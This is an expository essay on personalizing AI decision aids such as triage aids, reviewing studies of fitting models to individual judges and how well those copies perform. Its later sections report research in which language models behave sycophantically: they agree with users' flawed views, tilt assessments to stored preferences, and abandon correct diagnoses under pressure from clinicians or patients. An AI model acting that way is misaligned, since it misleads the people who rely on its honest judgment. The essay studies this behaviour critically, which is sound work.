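Another approach gives the model a list of the person's past choices instead of a profile. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) tried to fit three chatbots to one clinician, himself. The task was everyday triage, in which two patients need a doctor's one free appointment tomorrow. GPT-4o wrote the patient descriptions. Kohane decided 200 pairs, then asked GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same, three times each. He then repeated the test after showing the models his decisions on 100 other pairs.

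| Agreement with Kohane (kappa) | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| With 100 examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The examples brought GPT-4o closer to him and moved the other two models further away. Even the best kappa, 0.26, is modest. If the first and second patient are chosen about equally often, it means agreeing with him on 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On the hard pairs, where a clinician's own priorities should matter most, no model had a kappa above 0.11, with or without examples.

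Kohane sums up the effect of such a procedure in an Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average agreement with the clinician, P is its average agreement with itself across repeated runs, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Kohane sets λ to 1. For GPT-4o, its agreement with him rose by 0.09 and its consistency by 0.33, so the index is 0.42. The index is −0.34 for Gemini and −0.37 for Claude.

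With λ at 1, a model can get a high index by consistently disagreeing with the person. In another test, Kohane told the models to rank patients by the years of healthy life that treatment could save. GPT-4o then gave identical answers in all three runs and got an index of 1.07, the highest in the study, even though its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Anyone judging a personalized aid by the index should look at the index's two parts separately.

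Kohane also tested whether the models could learn an unusual rule. He used patients from three groups of increasing severity, and Claude ranked them exactly as he did. He then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain went first. Claude's agreement with him dropped to 0.31 and stayed there after it was given 81 example pairs. With the same examples, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The test had only 20 pairs, and all three models are now two years old, so how they ranked against each other means little. But a personalized aid is meant to learn this kind of unusual rule when the person really follows it.

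A later experiment may explain why examples can fail. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a user's preferences from past comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the labels so that every answer the user had rejected appeared as her choice. A model that had learned her preferences should have reversed many of its predictions, but about 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples, since accuracy on the training data fell steeply without them, in one case from 97% to 48%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. By analogy, an aid that reads a medic's log might detect that she sees many head injuries but miss how she responds to them. The explanation is plausible but unproven for Kohane's chatbots, because the users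 in this experiment were simulated and the models had special training that his chatbots lacked.

### Giving each user her own parameters

If the prompt is a poor place to store a person's preferences, builders can store them in the model's numbers instead. A reward model gives each possible answer a score, and developers train it on comparisons between answers. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the model predicts that the user will prefer A with probability

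P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An ordinary reward model uses the same scores for everybody. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build each user's score from a few shared scoring functions, which they call base functions, and give each user her own weights:

r(answer) = w₁ × f₁(answer) + w₂ × f₂(answer)

Say f₁ gives "treat the thief first" 2 points and "treat the bystander first" 1, while f₂ gives them 0 and 2. For a medic who weights f₁ at 1 and f₂ at 0.2, the thief scores 2.0 and the bystander 1.4, so the predicted chance that she chooses the thief is 65%. For a medic who weights both functions at 0.5, the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, and the predicted chance is 38%. Chandak and colleagues fitted a similar formula to physicians, but their four values have names. The base functions here have no labels after training, so nobody can tell a medic what her weights mean.

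It is hard to find a user's weights from a handful of choices, so Cai and colleagues start every user at the same weights. In training, they adjust the weights using a small part of one user's comparisons and test how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. They then update the shared starting weights and the base functions so that the next adjustment works better. Users whom the model predicts badly count for more in these updates. After training, the model needs only one or a few adjustments to fit a new user.

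They tested this method on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which real people rated chatbot answers. It had 1,287 usable participants with about six conversations each. The shared model predicted people's preferences 64.4% of the time, and the best personalized model 65.3%. Part of that gain came from a newer underlying model. With the older one that most rival methods used, personalization reached 64.9%. Two other methods that give each user her own weights did worse than the shared model, at 61.5% and 63.0%. The gain over the shared model was larger, at 1.8 points, on a second collection in which 40 people had compared summaries of Reddit posts and the method could use 50 to 100 comparisons from each person.

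The model was about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM participants it served worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cai and colleagues think these people's preferences are hard to learn because they are unusual or inconsistent. That may be true of some of them, but chance could produce a similar number. If each participant had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each one, the tenth with the lowest scores would still average about 37%. So the figure doesn't show whether the model serves people with unusual moral views well or badly.

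Later methods try to learn more from little data. Wang and colleagues write each past comparison directly into a small set of weights specific to one user, and report gains of up to 5.85 points over earlier methods, again with simulated users. *PerSPL* (2026) describes a way to use responses that a user never compared with anything, by having the model predict which ones she would like. This provides more training data, but the model is then trained partly on its own predictions.

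### Where a profile comes from

Fitting an aid to a person with a description or a distance formula requires measuring that person's profile. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* how Soar Technology's team measured profiles. Participants took psychometric tests for traits such as risk aversion, then answered probes, which are short triage dilemmas that each target one attribute. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action, ranging from favouring the patient who is more likely to survive to favouring the one in worse condition. Each answer gets a score on the attribute the probe targets.

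Cohn and colleagues then turn a person's scores into a curve that shows how often she leans each way. They preferred a curve to an average because, when they set a single number as the target, even algorithms they had designed to match it perfectly scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

The researchers estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next. They smoothed these few answers into a curve with kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method. The smoothing adds no information about the person, though it makes the curve look complete.

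The comparison between a medic and an aid uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their two curves are and is zero when the curves are identical. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) presents an alignment score of this general kind as a way to establish appropriate trust in an algorithm. But a medic and an aid with identical curves can still make different decisions. If the medic puts the blameless patient first in cases 1 to 5 out of ten and the aid does so in cases 6 to 10, their curves are the same but they disagree in every case.

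The deeper problem is that a profile has no ground truth. Nothing can show that a medic's merit focus is really 0.6 in the way that a patient's return with pneumonia can show that a radiologist misread a scan. The number has meaning only for a particular set of dilemmas and a particular way of scoring the answers. In their first study, which had ten participants, Cohn and colleagues had experts decide how much of an attribute each answer showed, but later concluded that fixed expert scores can introduce bias.

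Their replacement compares a person's answers with those of a calibration group, people who have answered both simple trade-offs and the realistic dilemmas. If people who strongly favour saving the most lives tend to give a certain answer, a newcomer who gives that answer probably favours saving the most lives too. This removes the experts' opinions, but the result now depends on who is in the group. Cohn and colleagues preferred the new scores because they predicted participants' trust better, which is different from describing the participants better. The attributes have changed too. The team started with denial of care, quality of life and mission success, moved on to maximization, orthodoxy and sacred values, and then to the number of lives saved and their quality. The program later arrived at the four attributes it tested in medics.

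Some evidence suggests that profiles capture more than the noise in one afternoon's answers. McVay and colleagues report that participants' answers to the written dilemmas predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. But the profiles may reflect habits and false beliefs as well as values, since all of these carry over from a questionnaire to a simulator.

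### What the accuracy figures mean for a real person

Models score highest, between 80% and 90%, when the target is an invented customer or a label that a scenario's author chose. When the target is what an actual person chose, the best results are about 63% for Kohane and 65% for the participants in PRISM. The tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but the higher scores don't give a medic reason to expect an aid to decide as she would 90% of the time.

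In the program's own trials, McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They took participants' profiles on all four attributes and found that a fitted aid came significantly closer to those profiles than an unfitted one. This is better evidence than a test against an invented target, but an aid can move closer to a medic's scores and still choose differently from her in many cases.

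An aid's accuracy also means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of an aid that knows nothing about the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user 70–75% of the time without seeing her profile, because people want many of the same things. Most medics would likewise agree on most patients, so an aid can have a high average accuracy and still be wrong in all of the few cases where one medic differs from her colleagues.

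Outsiders also can't easily judge how well an aid fits its user, who would be a better judge herself. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agree only moderately on how well an answer suits someone, and automatic judges' scores correlate with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.3.

A user's own choices also vary. Suppose a medic makes her usual choice in a given case nine times in ten. If she saw the same cases again, she would agree with her earlier decisions 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An aid that always made her usual choice would agree with her 90% of the time, so it would predict her choices better than her own earlier decisions do. No aid could do better without knowing when she would depart from her usual choice. A builder who tries to make the aid match all her past decisions is training it to reproduce her lapses.

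## Does a model of a person copy that person's errors?

A model of a person can be more accurate than the person if it leaves out their lapses. Psychologists found this decades before anyone fitted a language model to a medic, and they had the right answers, which most research on triage aids lacks.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of the same 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. The patients already had clear diagnoses, so Goldberg could check every rating.

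For each psychologist, he found the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings:

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁

Each formula was based only on how a psychologist tended to rate patients, without any information about the diagnoses. Yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula's ratings matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still matched the diagnoses better in 72% of the comparisons.

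This practice is called judgmental bootstrapping, because the judges seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps.

### Why the copy beats the original

Goldberg split a psychologist's accuracy into parts:

accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G measures how closely a psychologist's weights match the best possible ones. Rₑ is the accuracy of a formula that uses the best weights, and Rₛ is how closely she sticks to her own formula. For the average psychologist, the product of the three is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24. The remaining 0.04 of her accuracy comes from things she notices that a formula with fixed weights doesn't capture.

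The formula that replaces her is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1. It loses the extra 0.04, but its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31, slightly higher than hers.

G is still 0.68 because the formula uses her weights. The formula would have reached 0.46 with the best weights. Copying her therefore recovers 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between the average psychologist and the best formula. Most of the remaining gap is due to how she weights the scores.

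Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the usual explanation, that the formula extracts a judge's underlying policy from behaviour that varies for irrelevant reasons. He reasoned that if this policy is worth extracting, the judge's weights should do better than random ones. To test this, he and a colleague generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each of five tasks. They kept only the direction of each weight sensible so that, for example, better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every fact equal weight.

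| Task (correlation with the right answer) | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

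On average, the judges' weights did about as well as random ones, and equal weights beat them every time. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing which facts matter and which way each one points, but bad at combining them.

These results weaken the case for personalizing an aid to make it more accurate. One judge's formula differs from another's only in its weights, and in these tasks the weights didn't improve accuracy. A builder may still have a good reason to copy a medic's weights, but the reason would have to be that they express her values.

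Dawes also describes a study in which expert pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival once a statistical formula combined them. A model of the pathologists' ratings would presumably have been useless too, and a later review confirms this, reporting that the model's accuracy differed from theirs by −0.01.

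### How large the gain is

That review is one of two that show how far Goldberg's result generalizes. The larger, Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), is a draft of a paper they published the following year. It covers 259 judgment tasks from five decades of research. People's judgments had an average correlation of 0.55 with the right answer, and models of those people averaged 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. However, many of the tasks were laboratory exercises with two or three facts to weigh, and the figure for the models comes from a calculation like Goldberg's, not from testing the models on new cases.

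*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers only tasks that resemble real decisions and excludes studies in which the judges got feedback. The average gain across 52 tasks was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts, and 0.00 in the 14 medical tasks.

The medical result is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.12. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data for measurement error and similar flaws, the gain in medicine rose from 0.01 to 0.35. So large a change is better evidence of the correction's effect than of a gain in medicine, and a hospital has to work with measurements as they are. On this evidence, a builder shouldn't count on a simple model of an experienced doctor being more accurate than the doctor. Experts tend to be more consistent, so there is less noise to remove, and they may know things that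 a formula with fixed weights can't capture. A language model might capture more of that knowledge, but it could just as easily capture more of their mistakes.

The effect still appears in recent work with ordinary people. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in various cities for each month. Models trained on the estimates were more accurate than the estimates, and they helped most with cities in the Southern Hemisphere, which were the hardest. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some participants would not know that the seasons are reversed there. A model of someone who thinks January is cold in Sydney will also predict a cold January there, even if it removes her careless errors.

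### What the copy keeps

Suppose a doctor forecasts her patients' chances of survival, and half of her patients are heavy drinkers. Her forecasts are too low by 4 percentage points on average, which is a systematic bias. She is consistently 6 points more pessimistic than that about drinkers and 6 points less pessimistic about everyone else, which is a stable pattern. Her forecasts also shift up or down by 8 points depending on the day, which is occasion noise.

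Statisticians square errors before averaging them, because the squares of unrelated errors add up neatly. Her average squared error is

4² + 6² + 8² = 16 + 36 + 64 = 116

A perfect model of her removes the 64 and keeps the other 52, so the typical size of an error falls from about 10.8 points (the square root of 116) to about 7.2.

But the improvement is uneven. The model's forecasts are always 2 points too high for non-drinkers and 10 points too low for drinkers. The doctor's forecasts for drinkers are 2 points too low on some days and 18 too low on others. Suppose the hospital continues life support when the forecast is at least 20%. If a drinker's true chance is 25%, the doctor would forecast 23% or 7%, so the patient would stay on life support about half the time. The model would always forecast 15%, so the patient would always be taken off. A drinker whose true chance is 35% would be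 better off with the model, which would always forecast 25%, while the doctor would forecast 17% on her bad days. So removing the doctor's noise but keeping her bias helps some drinkers and ensures that others are taken off life support.

This assumes that the 6 points are a mistake. Suppose the number is instead her rating, from 0 to 100, of how strongly she favours continuing life support. Her pessimism about survival still lowers every rating by 4 points, and that is still an error. But the 6 points now come from a value, because she gives more weight than her colleagues do to what patients want. She therefore rates 6 points higher for patients who asked the doctors to try everything and 6 points lower for those who didn't.

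By her own standards, those 6 points belong in the rating. Her squared error is then 16 + 64 = 80, and a perfect model of her has a squared error of 16.

The alternative to a model of her is the average of many colleagues' ratings. Averaging mostly cancels out their stable patterns and daily swings, but if they are all as pessimistic as she is, that bias remains. The average then has an error of 16 if her own stable pattern is an error. If her pattern is a value, the average leaves out something she thinks belongs in the rating, so its error by her standards is 16 + 36 = 52.

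| Average squared error | The doctor | A model of her | The average of many colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If her pattern is an error | 116 | 52 | 16 |
| If her pattern is a value | 80 | 16 | 52 |

The ranking of the personal model and the colleagues' average depends on what the 36 is. Goldberg's psychologists were judging a matter of fact, so the top row applies, and his results match the order predicted there. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, the average model's correlated 0.31, and the pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35. A model of the pooled ratings did no better than the ratings themselves, presumably because pooling had already removed most of the noise.

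But the bottom row measures error by the doctor's own standards, so a model of a doctor who sincerely favours patients of one sex would also have an error of 16.

### When the whole profession is wrong

Pooling can't remove an error that everybody makes. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about which information is valid, a model of those judges will reproduce them.

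A model of a person can copy that person's errors. Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a 1917 study of American experts who rated corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed in their ratings of 500 ears, and a formula fitted to a typical expert's ratings matched the experts closely. But the formula had only a small correlation with the yield, so it was of little use.

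Knee X-rays are a modern case with more at stake. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a standard scale that doctors developed decades ago by studying white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much worse knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may miss damage that shows on the X-ray.

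A group of American researchers trained a neural network to predict from these X-rays how much pain the patients reported. Someone building software to read the X-rays might well train it to reproduce radiologists' grades instead. The researchers trained the network on about 25,000 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295 patients.

Among the patients in the test, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on a standard pain scale. When the researchers compared patients with equally severe knee damage, the gap shrank to 9.7 points if they measured severity by the radiologists' grade and to 6.1 if they used the network's score. So the grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%, which means that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade leaves out.

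The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the choice of target. When the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets averaged 4.9 times as much. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning from patients' pain instead of doctors' opinions, since even the network trained without Black patients did better than the grade.

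The network isn't a good guide to any one person's pain. It explained 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers also don't know which features of the knee it relies on. But if surgeons considered operating on everyone with both severe pain and severe damage, measuring damage with the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%. X-rays and pain scores can't show whether the extra operations would help those patients.

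Every radiologist could apply the scale perfectly and agree with every colleague. An aid fitted to one radiologist, or to all of them, would still miss what the scale misses. When researchers have no outcomes, they usually look for errors by comparing a doctor with her peers, which would not reveal the problem here.

### Judges who decide on bail

Researchers can also check the outcomes of court decisions, at least for some defendants. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until the trial. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) built a model that predicts from the case file whether a defendant will fail to return to court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, that risk is the only legal basis for the decision in non-felony cases there. The law has therefore already settled most of the question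 of values, and the judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will return.

The judges assessed risk poorly. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, says that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Some of this is occasion noise, meaning that the same judge may decide the same case differently at different times. A defendant's demeanour may also sway a judge, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance notes. The model gives the same answer whenever the facts in the file are the same.

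Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. This repeated Goldberg's experiment with far more data and had the same result. Following the predicted decisions would have worked out better than following the judges' real ones, so when the judges departed from their usual practice, it was mostly not because of insight. But the model of the judges did worse than the model trained on outcomes, because it had learned the judges' mistaken ideas about who was risky.

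Goldberg could compare predictions with known diagnoses, but when a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Judges also see things that are not in the file, so a defendant who looks safe on paper may have given the judge a good reason for concern. Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around both problems, which makes their estimate of how much better a model would do less direct than Goldberg's comparison. Decisions to stop life support also hide the alternative outcome, since nobody finds out what would have happened to the patient if treatment had continued.

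### Phone permissions

The models of psychologists and judges were simple by today's standards, and their builders did not intend them to serve the people they copied. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) tested language models intended to do so. The models decided whether a phone app should get access to data or features such as the user's location, camera or contacts. These decisions are very different from triage, but the experiment measured both how well the models matched their users and whether the decisions were safe.

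The researchers recruited 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain. Each wrote a short statement about privacy and then decided on a series of requests from popular apps. Together they made 14,682 decisions. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 then decided on the same requests, once as generic models with no information about the user and once as personalized models with the user's statement.

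| Share of decisions (%) | GPT-4o, generic | GPT-4o, personalized | Mistral, generic | Mistral, personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 66.5 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |
| Allowed what the user refused | 16.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 6.4 |
| Refused what the user allowed | 17.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 | 23.7 |

Personalization raised agreement by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Mistral. It also made both models more cautious overall, so they less often allowed something the user had refused. The effect varied widely between users, with agreement rising by 55 points for one and falling by 33 for another. Some of the users who lost most from personalization had made statements that contradicted their own decisions, such as describing themselves as relaxed about privacy and then refusing most requests.

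The researchers called a request sensitive if granting it brought the user no apparent benefit or had nothing to do with the app's purpose, and they expected users to refuse it. Users allowed 45% of these requests. The researchers had picked well-known apps, and they think users may have allowed the requests because they trusted those apps.

On sensitive requests, personalization made Mistral less safe. The share of cases in which it allowed what the user had refused, when refusing was also the safe choice, doubled from 4.38% (43 decisions) to 8.77% (86 decisions). GPT-4o showed no such increase. Groschupp and colleagues link this kind of failure to users who had stated very permissive preferences, such as "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". People who write such things may still refuse when a particular app asks for their contacts for no reason. A model that takes the statement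 literally copies an exaggeration that the person doesn't act on.

Personalized GPT-4o gave the expected refusal to 87% of sensitive requests, compared with 55% for the users themselves, so copying their choices perfectly would have made it worse. Because it differed from the users, it protected them from some of their own decisions, which is a reason not to judge an aid by how often it agrees with its user.

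Some users may not mind sharing their data, and for them allowing a pointless request is a preference rather than a mistake. The researchers examined this to a limited extent by later showing users some of the personalized GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons, including 611 where it had disagreed with them about whether to grant access. The users now sided with the model in 49% of these cases, stood by their own choice in 42%, and were unsure about the rest.

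The users had read the model's reasons first, so the 49% includes both people who noticed a mistake and people who were persuaded by a plausible explanation, and Groschupp and colleagues can't separate the two. Users switched to the model's answer 60% of the time when they had allowed a request and the model refused it, but only 27% of the time when they had refused and the model allowed it. Many of them had probably tapped "allow" without much thought, and a model trained on those taps would have learned to do the same. A less likely explanation is that people just find a cautious answer easier to accept.

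## Does an assistant that knows its user start agreeing with the user's mistakes?

A model fitted to someone's past judgments can copy the errors in them. Many assistants also adapt during use, by saving facts about the user and drawing on earlier conversations. This can spread mistakes in another way, because the assistant may give the answer its user seems to want even when it could have given the right one. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or balance.

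### How a preference gets into an unrelated answer

Most assistants with a memory use the same language model for every user. Separate software stores notes about each user, picks some of them when she asks a question, and adds them to the prompt. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when the software picks notes that resemble the question. For example, a user asks for audio to help her sleep, the software finds a note that she likes music with a strong rhythm, and the model recommends fast tracks.

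Political opinions can spread in the same way. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, then opened new chats and asked eight questions about other topics. ChatGPT mentioned "economy" and "local" more often to the Republican user, and "democracy" and "global" more often to the Democratic user. The study is small and ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so we can't judge the size of the effect from it.

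A careful assistant would ignore stored preferences that have no bearing on the question. Feng and colleagues gave people and models a question with one stored preference and asked whether the answer should use it. People rejected irrelevant preferences 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B, even though the instructions told the models to judge whether each preference applied. When there were three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases and GPT-5 in none.

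### When a preference tilts a judgment

A user's preference can change how a model assesses something, which can do more harm than a bad music recommendation. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models under four conditions: no information about the user, a profile with ten attributes, excerpts from past conversations, and both the profile and the excerpts.

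One profile described a young man committed to philosophical pragmatism who found German Idealism deliberately obscure. When asked how to evaluate the German Idealist Hegel, GPT-5.4 called him a towering figure, but said that "from your stated preference" the main point was probably that he often turns insight into fog.

Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means as balanced as a generic answer. The 13 models averaged 87 with no information about the user, 67 with past conversations, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. Some models scored only about 50 when they had no preference to follow, so the score must also reflect something besides the user's preference. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, and 95% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

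Hegel's importance is a matter of opinion, and a pragmatist might want a pragmatist's view of him. But medical questions are often matters of fact. Suppose an assistant has a note that a doctor thinks hospitals keep heavy drinkers on life support too long, and she asks it for a drinker's chance of survival. Her view may be relevant to what should be done, but it doesn't change the patient's chances. If the assistant lowers the forecast to suit her, her view counts twice, first in the forecast and again in her decision.

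Profiles also made some answers less accurate and less complete. Accuracy on tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge fell by up to 4.3 percentage points. When users asked for advice, the share of options useful to them that the models mentioned fell from 81% without a profile to 44% with one. For example, when asked about earning extra income, the models were less likely to suggest consulting work to users in poor health. A doctor would find an omission like this hard to notice because nothing in the answer is false.

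Wang, Wu and colleagues tried instructing the models to check first whether the personal information was needed. This removed many of the pointless references to users' lives but only partly restored balance. GPT-5.4-mini's balance score rose from 20 to 48, compared with almost 100 when it had no information about the user.

### Why models use preferences they should ignore

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found that models can often tell which preferences are relevant, so an inability to tell may not explain why they use irrelevant ones. On one test, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the irrelevant preferences when asked only to label preferences as relevant or not, but it used the same preferences heavily when asked to write the reply, scoring 9.4 on a scale from 1 (no irrelevant preferences in the reply) to 10.

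Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leans towards using a preference:

score = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each label. A positive score means the model will probably use the preference. When the prompt required the model to write an answer after the labels, scores rose for both relevant and irrelevant preferences. The model could still tell them apart about as well as before, but it leaned towards using all of them. Requiring a fixed phrase instead of an answer did not have this effect.

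Suppose an irrelevant preference scores −1 when the model only has to label it, which corresponds to a 27% probability of "apply". When the model has to write an answer, the score rises to 1.4 and the probability to 80%. If scores rise by 2.4 on average, subtracting 2.4 from each brings this score back to −1.

Jang and colleagues estimated the average rise on a separate set of cases and subtracted it. On one test, this correction raised the share of irrelevant preferences that Ministral 8B rejected from 15% to 71%. The replies improved less. On another test, the same model's score for irrelevant preferences in its replies fell only from 5.4 to 4.9, and Gemma's results did not change.

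Asking the model to label the preferences in a separate request, before it wrote anything, worked better on some tests. Gemma's score fell from 9.4 to 1.1 on the test where it had done badly. The gains were smaller when the models had to infer preferences from old conversations, where Ministral 14B's score fell from 7.3 to 6.2. A builder can use this method with any model, whereas the subtraction requires access to the model's probabilities.

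### Whether more context means more agreement

These experiments mostly used invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 students and a chatbot. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged that the poster behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

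The table shows how often that happened without any context, and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

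Knowing the user may not be the main cause of the sycophancy. Adding machine-written conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain much of their effect. GPT-5.1 did not become more sycophantic when it had information about its user.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) even found a benefit. Personal information made models more emotionally supportive in every role, but it also made them less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem when they gave personal advice, possibly because details about a person give an adviser grounds for disagreeing with her. It had no such effect on moral judgments, and it made models give way more in debates. A medical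 aid is usually an adviser, but a doctor who argues with it may turn the exchange into a debate.

### When someone suggests the wrong diagnosis

Diagnoses can be right or wrong, so they show more clearly whether a model copies a mistake. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. It then named a wrong diagnosis, told the models that other people favoured it, and asked them to reconsider. Those people were experienced clinicians in one version and neighbours with no medical training in the other.

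Every model was less accurate after advice from the clinicians than after advice from the neighbours, by 5 to 38 percentage points. GPT-5-mini changed 116 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after the clinicians' advice, compared with 15 after the neighbours'. In 88% of those 116 cases, it switched to the diagnosis the clinicians had suggested. It could have declined to give a diagnosis, but did so in only 43 of the cases it had first got right.

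The models already had all the evidence and the clinicians added none, though it is reasonable to give clinicians' opinions more weight than neighbours'. A doctor who tells her aid what she suspects before asking for a second opinion may therefore hear her own opinion repeated.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the models adopted the patient's belief 23% of the time, rising to 32% when it was a plausible alternative. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted plausible alternatives 11% and 16% of the time. Gemma 3 27B accepted made-up diseases in half of its conversations, while Claude never did.

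Counting only the cases where a model adopts the patient's belief understates the problem. When the patient suggested a plausible alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 42% of the time, usually to something the patient had not suggested. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many cases were hard and the first answer was often wrong. But on the easier set of cases, every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 32 points, when patients pressed a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

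The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of medical training. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 trained for medicine, changed its diagnosis under pressure from patients much less often than the original (48% against 79% for plausible alternatives). But in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, the medical models, including MedGemma, were generally the most easily misled by clinicians. Perhaps medical training makes a model less likely to change its answer for patients but more likely to change it for doctors, which would be a bad combination in an aid used by a doctor, though neither study tests this.

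The models in the two diagnosis studies had no stored information about anyone, and the memory studies dealt mostly with opinions and everyday conflicts. None of these studies tested whether an aid that has worked with a doctor for months adopts her false beliefs. I think it probably would to some extent, since stored preferences and clinicians' opinions each shift the models' answers on their own.

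### An aid that corrects its user in secret

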